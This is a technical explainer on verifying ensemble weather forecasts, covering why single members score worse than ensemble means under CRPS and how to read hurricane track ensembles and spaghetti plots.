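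CRPS = E|X − Y| − ½E|X − X′| = ½E|X − Y|.

The average absolute error of one member is therefore twice the CRPS of the ensemble. The proof does not assume a normal distribution, and because the result holds for every starting state, it also holds for averages over calm and unsettled days.

For an imperfect ensemble, the two distances differ, but rearranging the formula still gives

E|X − Y| = CRPS + ½E|X − X′|.

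Scoring one member adds back the spread term that the CRPS subtracts, and so penalises spread.

Yang and colleagues use the same two distances for a different spread-skill ratio, E|X − X′| divided by E|X − Y|. The target is again 1, but with normal distributions an ensemble whose usual ratio is 0.8 scores 0.88 on this one. Ratios from papers that use different formulas are therefore not directly comparable.

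### Why ranking by one member rewards overconfidence

The table applies these formulas to the normal example, in which the outcome has a standard deviation of 1 around the ensemble mean.

| Spread s of the members | Root-mean-square error of one member | Average absolute error of one member | Expected fair CRPS of the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.798 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.89 | 0.610 |
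| 0.8 | 1.28 | 1.02 | 0.570 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.13 | 0.564 |
| 1.2 | 1.56 | 1.25 | 0.569 |

An ensemble with 20% too little spread has a member error of 1.28, lower than the perfect ensemble's 1.41, although its probabilities are overconfident and its CRPS is worse. The member error keeps falling as the spread shrinks and is lowest when all the members are identical.

The effect can hide a loss of accuracy. Suppose a second ensemble's mean has 10% more error than the perfect ensemble's mean, and its spread is only 80% of that error. A member's error is then 1.1 × 1.28 = 1.409, slightly lower than the 1.414 for a member of the perfect ensemble, even though the second ensemble's CRPS is 11% worse.

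FourCastNet 3 beat the IFS in a comparison of single members. Both forecasts were sharp, so neither gained from blurring, but the comparison is fair only if both ensembles have the same ratio of spread to error. If two ensembles had the same ensemble-mean error but one had a ratio of 0.9 instead of 1, its members' error would be 5% lower. FourCastNet 3 had too little spread between about one day and eight days, so some of its advantage at those lead times may come from that. Its full ensemble also beat the IFS ensemble on both CRPS and ensemble-mean error, which is better evidence that it is more accurate.

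### The penalty at long lead times

For a calibrated ensemble, the 41% penalty applies at every lead time. It matters more at long lead times because the errors are larger and a member eventually does worse than a forecast of the seasonal average.

In units of the weather's normal variability, always forecasting the seasonal average has an error of 1. A calibrated member's error is √2 times the ensemble mean's, so it reaches 1 when the ensemble mean's error is only 0.71. At that point the ensemble mean still explains half the variance of the weather, but a single member is no better than the seasonal average. At much longer lead times, a member is no closer to the actual weather than a random day from the same season, and its error is 1.41.

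The anomaly correlation, which compares forecast and observed departures from the seasonal average, shows the same gap. If members vary as much as the real weather, the correlation is √(1 − e²) for the mean of a large ensemble and the square of that, 1 − e², for one member. Bonev and colleagues give 0.55 as the usual threshold for a skilful forecast. One member falls to that level when the ensemble mean is still at 0.74.

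### Comparing a member with a deterministic model

McGibbon and colleagues report that a single member of ACE2.5 was less accurate than the model's deterministic predecessor at every lead time. At day 5, the member's error in 500 hPa height was 58% larger.

Most of that gap comes from drawing a single member. The mean of nine members was 17% worse than the deterministic model, and multiplying 1.17 by 1.34, the expected ratio of a single member's error to that of a nine-member mean, gives the full gap. Sampling noise makes the error of a nine-member mean about 5% larger than that of a very large ensemble's mean, so without it the 17% difference would be about 11%. The ensemble mean of the six-hourly version was 6% better than the deterministic model. McGibbon and colleagues attribute most of its lead over the daily version to longer training, with four times as many weight updates, rather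 than to the time step itself. A reader who saw only single-member scores could have concluded that noise and the CRPS had made the model much less accurate.

The opposite mistake is to compare the CRPS of an ensemble with the CRPS of a deterministic forecast. If both networks capture the same information about the weather, the ensemble scores better, again by a factor of √2 in the normal example. The comparison is reasonable for choosing between two finished products, because probabilities are useful, but it doesn't show which network captures more information about the weather. To judge that, the natural comparison is between the error of the ensemble mean and the error of a deterministic model trained on squared error.

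### What one member can show

Some properties, such as the power spectrum, belong to each member separately, so one member is enough to test them. Bonev and colleagues averaged the power spectra of one member over all the forecasts in 2020 and compared them with ERA5. At a lead time of 15 days, the relative error stayed within about 20% at all wavelengths. If the forecasts blurred with lead time, they would have lost power at the shortest wavelengths.

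A single run can also help test whether a model is stable. FourCastNet 3 ran for 60 days, or 240 steps, with sharp maps and almost unchanged spectra, but one stable run doesn't prove that every run will be stable. In the small version of FGN without rollout training, only about one forecast in a thousand broke down, so a developer who checked a few members could easily miss the fault.

Maps of a member can show whether its variables are physically consistent. In a forecast of the Atlantic storm Dennis from 11 February 2020, the winds were strong where the pressure field implied they should be. This is evidence of realism in one case, but it doesn't show how likely the storm was to take that path.

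Averaging one member's errors over many starting dates can also reveal bias, because the member's random departures largely cancel and leave the systematic error. Bonev and colleagues did this and found a slight cold bias at 850 hPa and low geopotential near the equator. The method works best with new noise on each date, because a fixed seed could leave part of the noise in the average.

Sharpness is also indirect evidence about spread. Brenowitz and colleagues trained several versions of an older FourCastNet network and found that those with finer internal grids produced more spread for the same error. But an ensemble with too little spread can still have sharp members, as in the Norwegian model Bris.

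### Lagged ensembles

Brenowitz and colleagues used lagged ensembles to score deterministic models probabilistically without also testing a particular perturbation method. A lagged ensemble treats forecasts from different starting times as members. For a nominal five-day forecast valid at noon on Saturday, they take nine forecasts for that moment, started every 12 hours from two days before the nominal start to two days after it, so the lead times run from three to seven days. Forecasters could not issue this ensemble in real time, because some runs start after the nominal start, but it needs only an archive of past forecasts and has nothing to tune.

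They applied the method to forecasts from 2018. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, two deterministic neural models, both had lower error than ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based run, and GraphCast's advantage grew with lead time. The three models' lagged ensembles had almost the same CRPS, with Pangu-Weather's the best at many lead times for 500 hPa geopotential. GraphCast's lagged ensemble had less spread for a given error.

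A second experiment suggests that rollout training on squared error is the cause. Brenowitz and colleagues fine-tuned the older FourCastNet on rollouts of increasing length, up to about three days. The deterministic error fell considerably, but the CRPS and the error of the ensemble mean improved much less and the spread dropped sharply, because much of the apparent gain came from blurring.

The members in this method are not exchangeable, since a three-day forecast is usually better than a seven-day one, and the shorter lead times make the score too optimistic. Equal weights may also favour smooth models. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025), which tests a loss designed to reduce blurring, explains that equal weights hurt a model less if it smooths early.

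### Turning single forecasts into probabilities

Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, use past outcomes to add uncertainty to a deterministic forecast. For one place and lead time, they collect a year or two of forecasts and the outcomes that followed. They then assign each forecast value a probability distribution, choosing the distributions that give the lowest average CRPS, provided that a higher forecast never leads to lower quantiles. This lowest average is the potential CRPS.

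Potential CRPS depends only on the order of the forecasts, so a model cannot improve its score by shrinking its forecasts towards the average. In a simulation, Gneiting and colleagues forecast the mean, the median and the 90th percentile of the same distributions. The root-mean-square errors were 7.58, 7.75 and 12.46, but the potential CRPS was 3.52 for all three, because the forecasts carried the same information.

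On 2020 data, GraphCast beat both Pangu-Weather and ECMWF's high-resolution run for sea-level pressure, 2-metre temperature and 10-metre wind speed at every lead time from one to ten days, when all three started from ECMWF's analysis. The lagged test found a near tie, but it used different years and variables and also measured something different. The potential CRPS corrects for a forecast that varies too little, whereas a lagged ensemble built from such a forecast has too little spread. GraphCast could plausibly be the best source of information about tomorrow's temperature and still be a poor basis for an ensemble.

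The potential CRPS of ECMWF's high-resolution run was close to the CRPS of its operational ensemble. As an estimate of the ensemble's CRPS, it was somewhat too low for one-day forecasts and too high for seven- and ten-day forecasts, where an ensemble has more information about which weather patterns are possible. The method needs hundreds of past cases. It also scores one variable at one place, so it cannot show whether a map is physically consistent.

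A single ensemble member converted into probabilities still scores worse than the ensemble mean converted the same way. Suppose the ensemble mean explains half the variance of the weather and the distributions are normal. The converted ensemble mean then has a CRPS of 0.40, in units of the weather's standard deviation. The converted member has a CRPS of 0.49, which is 22% worse, because its random part remains in the forecast. That is still better than the seasonal distribution, at 0.56. Without conversion, the member is only as accurate as the seasonal average.

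### Choosing the same test for every model

A more direct approach is to build an ensemble from the deterministic model and score that, as *GenCast* (2023) does by perturbing GraphCast's starting states. This ensemble beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on CRPS for only 27% of targets, mostly at short lead times, and GenCast beat the GraphCast ensemble on 99.6%. GraphCast's deterministic scores were strong, but the probabilistic scores of its ensemble were not. A different way of perturbing it might have done better.

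Whichever method an evaluator uses, the models need to be scored against the same reference for the truth. Gupta and colleagues scored three ensembles against ERA5 and then against their own analysis, which is smoother for humidity. With the same forecasts, all three ensembles' scores for 700 hPa humidity improved against the smoother reference by the equivalent of 12 to 24 hours of lead time. Scores for 500 hPa geopotential barely changed.

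Brenowitz and colleagues recommend scoring the full ensemble when a model already produces one. Such a model doesn't need a substitute like the potential CRPS, which Gneiting and colleagues designed for single-valued forecasts. Computing time is also a weak reason to run only one member of FourCastNet 3, because a 15-day forecast takes about a minute on one GPU and 50 members take less than an hour.

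## Hurricane forecasts: one track read out of fifty or more

Hurricane forecasters use the average position of all the ensemble members, or the share of members that bring the storm to a given place. Google's CRPS-trained models do very well on both. A single member is much less accurate, but it is easy to mistake for the forecast because each member is drawn as a line on a map. A track picked out because it looks alarming is not evidence that the risk is higher than the whole ensemble shows.

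### From many tracks to one forecast

A program called a tracker searches each member's maps for storm centres and joins them into tracks. Alet and colleagues ran one on FGN's forecasts and matched a track to a real storm if the track began within 100 km of the storm. They computed a mean position and probabilities from the matched tracks.

The ensemble-mean position is the average of the members' positions at one time. Some members lose the storm along the way, so Alet and colleagues used the mean only while at least half of the members still had a storm. With 56 members, the mean track can therefore continue even when 28 of them have no storm. It shows where the storm would be if it survived, but doesn't give the probability that it survives.

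The track probability for a cell of a 1° grid (about 110 km from north to south) is the share of members whose storm centre lies in that cell at a given time. If 7 of 56 members put the centre in the cell around a city, the probability is 12.5%. Damaging winds can reach well beyond the centre, so the chance of damage in the city is higher than that.

At lead times of 3 to 5.5 days, FGN's mean position was about as accurate as GenCast's at a lead time one day shorter. Part of this advantage came from FGN's six-hour steps, which make a storm easier for the tracker to follow. A version of FGN with GenCast's 12-hour steps lost some of the advantage but was still more accurate than GenCast from two days onwards.

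FGN's track probabilities also had more economic value than GenCast's up to five days ahead, for almost every ratio of preparation cost to avoidable loss at which either model was useful. The gain was largest at longer lead times and for users whose preparations cost little compared with the loss. These users should prepare even when the probability of a hit is low, but a single track doesn't give a probability. Suppose a port can spend 5 to avoid a loss of 100, and a calibrated ensemble gives a 10% chance of a hit. Always preparing in this situation costs 5, and never preparing costs 10 on average. A port that follows one random member prepares only 10% of the time, which costs 0.5 on average, and misses 90% of the hits, which costs another 9. The total of 9.5 is only slightly less than the cost of never preparing.

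The mean position can also mislead when members send a storm in different directions. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Typhoon Bualoi in 2025, when the members of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble split into distinct clusters. Suppose half the members place a storm 300 km north of some point and half place it 300 km south. The mean position is then 300 km wrong whichever happens, while a randomly chosen member is right half the time and 600 km wrong the other half. Only the whole ensemble shows that there are two possible paths with equal chances.

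Chalumeau and colleagues scored each whole ensemble by turning its storm positions into a smooth map of probability density and measuring the density where the storm went. FGN did better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, and better than GenCast for 61%. Its density at the observed position was typically about 2.5 times that of the physics-based ensemble. In a separate test, FourCastNet 3 did better than the physics-based ensemble for 58% of 106 storms from 2021 to 2023.

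Chalumeau and colleagues chose storms known to have reached hurricane strength and scored only members in which the tracker found the storm. Their test therefore doesn't show how often members produce hurricanes that never form. They also found calibration errors in the rank histograms of the 2025 forecasts.

### Google's ensemble mean in the 2025 season

The Google forecast that the US National Hurricane Center verified in 2025 was an ensemble mean. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) lists it as GDMI. It came from WeatherNext Cyclones, a relative of FGN that was also trained on records of past tropical cyclones. According to Hugging Face's *WeatherNext Cyclones* page, the model ran live that season under the name FNV3, and GDMI was the centre's post-processed version. Global models usually finish too late for the forecast being prepared, so the centre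 takes the previous run and shifts it to match the storm's current position.

The table gives average Atlantic track errors in kilometres, converted from nautical miles, with NOAA's GFS model for comparison. The last column gives the estimated error of one random member of Google's ensemble. This estimate assumes that the ensemble is calibrated, so that a member's typical error is about 1.4 times that of the ensemble mean.

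| Lead time | Google ensemble mean | Official forecast | GFS, single run | GFS ensemble mean | One Google member (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 49 | 58 | 85 | 74 | 70 |
| 2 days | 77 | 91 | 146 | 127 | 110 |
| 3 days | 123 | 151 | 238 | 186 | 170 |
| 4 days | 207 | 211 | 410 | 271 | 290 |
| 5 days | 321 | 312 | 671 | 356 | 450 |

The mean of Google's ensemble was more accurate than the official forecast for the first three days and about as accurate after that. A randomly chosen member would have been less accurate than the official forecast at every lead time. At four and five days, it would also have been less accurate than the mean of the American physics-based ensemble, even though Google's model was the better one.

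The table covers only one season, a small sample of 170 forecasts at one day and 59 at five days, several of them for the same storm. It omits the first two storms because Google's forecasts were not yet available. But results from the eastern North Pacific also support the accuracy of Google's mean, which had a five-day error of 162 km there, compared with 207 km for the official forecast.

*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) reports that WeatherNext Cyclones had an average advantage of a day or more over leading operational models in forecasting the track, intensity and size of storms from 2023 to 2025. Adding it to a weighted average of several models also improved that average substantially. In September 2026, Local 10 News reported in *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* that Google's model was leading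 again.

### Lines that look alike

"Spaghetti plots" draw many tracks on one map. The term confuses enough people that ABC News included it in a guide to hurricane vocabulary, *Spaghetti models, rapid intensification, storm surge. Confused?* (2026). Some of these plots show the members of one ensemble, while others mix forecasts from different models, so lines that look the same need to be read differently.

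| Line | How forecasters make it | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Run of a deterministic physics-based model, such as GFS | One run from the best estimate of the starting state | A forecast with no measure of its uncertainty |
| Run of a deterministic neural model, such as AIFS Single | One run of a network trained on squared error | Closer to an average outcome, often with a blurred storm |
| Ensemble member | One run with its own random noise, perturbed starting state or both | One possible outcome |
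| Ensemble mean | Average position of the members that still have a storm | A central forecast of the track |
| Official forecast | Forecasters' judgement after comparing models | The basis for warnings |

If the storm reaches Florida in 30 of an ensemble's 50 members, the ensemble gives that outcome a probability of 60%. Counting 6 of 10 lines that reach Florida on a plot that mixes models doesn't give a probability, because the models differ in accuracy and share many of the same observations, and some of the lines are averages that include other lines on the plot.

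The single GFS run in the table of track errors is deterministic, so the factor of 1.4 for a member doesn't apply to it. Its five-day error in the Atlantic was still almost twice that of the GFS ensemble mean. In the eastern North Pacific the two had nearly equal errors at every lead time, so the Atlantic gap probably reflects a few storms that the single run got badly wrong. A user can't tell from a single run which storms those will be, though the spread of an ensemble gives some warning.

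The difference also matters when a new forecast arrives. A deterministic run changes because new observations have changed its starting state, while a member also changes because it has new random noise. Suppose member 12 showed landfall in Texas last night and shows it in Louisiana this morning. The two tracks are separate draws, which typically lie 1.4 times the spread apart even when the ensemble's probabilities haven't changed, so the shift isn't evidence of a trend. Cangialosi and colleagues treat consistency from one forecast to the next as important in its own right, because people plan around it. From 2023 to 2025, the official Atlantic forecasts for four and five days ahead changed less between issues than the GFS and ECMWF runs did.

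### One alarming track

In a calibrated ensemble, each member and the real storm are independent draws from the same distribution. If a hurricane has a 10% chance of hitting a city, a member that shows a hit has a 10% chance of being right, even if its map is detailed.

The chance that at least one member shows a hit is much larger than the chance that any given member does. If each of 50 members independently has a 2% chance of showing landfall at a given city, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. Someone who looks for an alarming track will therefore usually find one, even though the storm misses the city 49 times in 50.

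The effect is stronger along a coast. Suppose a storm has a 2% chance of hitting each of 30 cities, can hit only one of them, and has a 40% chance of missing them all. On average, about 19 of the cities will have a direct hit in at least one of 50 members, but the storm will hit at most one city.

Larger ensembles estimate the probability better and also produce more alarming tracks. The table shows both effects for independent members.

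| Members | Chance that at least one shows a 2% event | Chance that at least one shows a 0.1% event | Typical sampling error of a 2% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 5% | 2.0 points |
| 64 | 73% | 6% | 1.8 points |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 63% | 0.4 points |
| 7,424 | Nearly 100% | 99.9% | 0.2 points |

Small changes in the number of members showing a landfall mean little in a 50-member ensemble. If the true probability of landfall is 2%, no member shows it in 36% of forecasts, one member does in 37%, and three or more do in 8%. A jump from zero to three members could look like a growing threat when the risk hasn't changed. WeatherNext Cyclones can run up to 1,000 members, and its developers found these ensembles better at capturing rare events than 50-member ones. Users have to count the members showing an event to benefit from the larger ensemble.

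### The best-member trap

After a storm, someone can always find the member that came closest. Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Huge Ensembles Part II*, tested how this best member changes with ensemble size, for weather in general. They made a 15-day forecast with 7,424 members from each day of June, July and August 2023. They reused their 29 networks, which they had not trained with the CRPS, and ran each from 256 perturbed starting states.

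At each grid point, Mahesh and colleagues found the member with the smallest temperature error about ten days ahead. Going from a small ensemble to the full one cut that error by at least half, because a larger sample from the same distribution is more likely to include a value close to the outcome. But the forecast as a whole barely improved, with a CRPS less than 5% better than that of a 58-member version. Mahesh and colleagues warn that nobody can know in advance which member will be best, so they don't consider the measure useful for making forecasts. The best member also differs between grid points, so no single member's map has all of these small errors.

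In a simple model, the members' storm positions scatter around a centre with a standard deviation of 100 km in each direction, and the real storm passes exactly through that centre. A random member is then 125 km away on average. The nearest of n members is on average 125/√n km away, which is 18 km for 50 members, 4 km for 1,000 and 1.5 km for 7,424. A member chosen before the storm still has an average error of 125 km, whatever the ensemble's size.

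Waiting to see which member starts well helps less than it seems. Suppose members' departures from the mean after one day and after five days have a correlation of 0.5, and a forecaster picks a member that was exactly right after one day. In units of the spread at five days, that member's typical error is then

√(2 × (1 − 0.5²)) = 1.22,

down from 1.41 for a random member. The ensemble mean has an error of 1 without any selection. The picked member beats the mean only if the correlation is above 0.71, and by then the forecaster could also use the new observations to start a new ensemble.

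Comparing an ensemble's good and bad members can suggest what caused an event, and researchers don't need to know beforehand which member will be best. Mahesh and colleagues describe an earlier study of the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest, which found that the members with the most accurate forecasts also placed a plume of moist air correctly.

### Track maps and the public

The US National Hurricane Center's cone shows where a storm's centre will probably go. The agency draws a circle around each forecast position, large enough to contain two-thirds of its forecast errors from the past five years. For the Atlantic in 2026, the radius is 176 km at three days and 370 km at five. If errors stay the same size, the storm's centre will be outside the circle about one time in three at each lead time, so the chance that it stays inside all the circles is at most two-thirds.

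The cone doesn't depend on an ensemble and has the same size for every storm in a season. Hurricane Melissa in October 2025 was hard to forecast, with weak steering winds and, according to NOAA, a large spread among models. Even so, the official forecast four days before landfall had the storm crossing western Jamaica, with an error of only 20 km. But the cone could not show that this track was more uncertain than usual. An ensemble with the right spread can show that.

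Semana's *El error al leer los mapas de huracanes* (October 2026) reported on a study which found that updated hurricane maps did not make people feel more exposed to danger. Even a map that shows uncertainty correctly may not change how people judge their own risk.

In a CNN (2025) report, John Cangialosi of the National Hurricane Center called AI an amazing tool but said that no model can give exactly the right answer for a storm's track, intensity, structure or impacts. *Spann warns Alabamians of hurricane disinformation 'cesspool' on social media* (Blevins, 2026) reports that the Alabama meteorologist James Spann warned in August 2026 about hurricane misinformation and unreliable long-range forecasts. A long-range map shared online could come from a deterministic run or from one ensemble member, and neither gives the chance that the storm will form.

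Rasp and colleagues likewise tell users of WeatherNext to follow official alerts when life and property are at stake. The National Hurricane Center publishes the chance that a storm will form within two days and within seven days. In the Atlantic in 2025, its two-day probabilities generally matched how often storms formed, but its seven-day probabilities were too low in the 10–30% range.

### Members as planning scenarios

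A planner sometimes needs one complete course of events, which neither a mean track nor a probability map provides. For example, an emergency manager assessing whether two towns will need the same rescue crews must know when wind and rain reach each town in the same storm. A single ensemble member gives times, places and winds that all come from one simulated storm.

Evidence from hurricanes supports this use. Chalumeau and colleagues compared the strongest wind and lowest pressure in each member's storm. In real hurricanes, stronger winds go with lower pressure. The rank correlation was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, close to the −0.88 in ECMWF's analyses. FGN came this close even though its loss scores wind and pressure separately.

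Planning with several scenarios also accounts for outcomes that an average hides. Suppose 10 of 50 members strengthen a storm by 60 knots in a day, and the other 40 strengthen it by 10. The mean increase is 20 knots, below the 30-knot threshold for rapid intensification, although the ensemble gives rapid intensification a 20% chance. A planner could prepare for one member from each group, weighting the two scenarios at 20% and 80%. For a storm like Bualoi, the planner could take one member from each cluster of tracks.

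The huge ensemble offers a similar example for heat. On 23 August 2023, Kansas City reached 34 °C in very humid air, and the heat index, which combines temperature and humidity, reached 43 °C. Ten days earlier, no member of ECMWF's ensemble had forecast both heat and humidity as strong as what occurred, but some of the huge ensemble's 7,424 members had. Others showed a hotter and drier day, or no heatwave at all. A hospital might plan for the humid scenario and a fire service for the dry one, and each would estimate the probability of its scenario from all 7,424 members.

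A hurricane's actual winds may be stronger than those in the strongest ensemble member. Chalumeau and colleagues found that FGN and GenCast tend to underestimate peak winds at short and intermediate lead times, and WeatherNext 3 has too little spread in storm intensity. A planner who needs an upper limit should therefore use winds stronger than those in any member, or a forecast corrected against observed storms.
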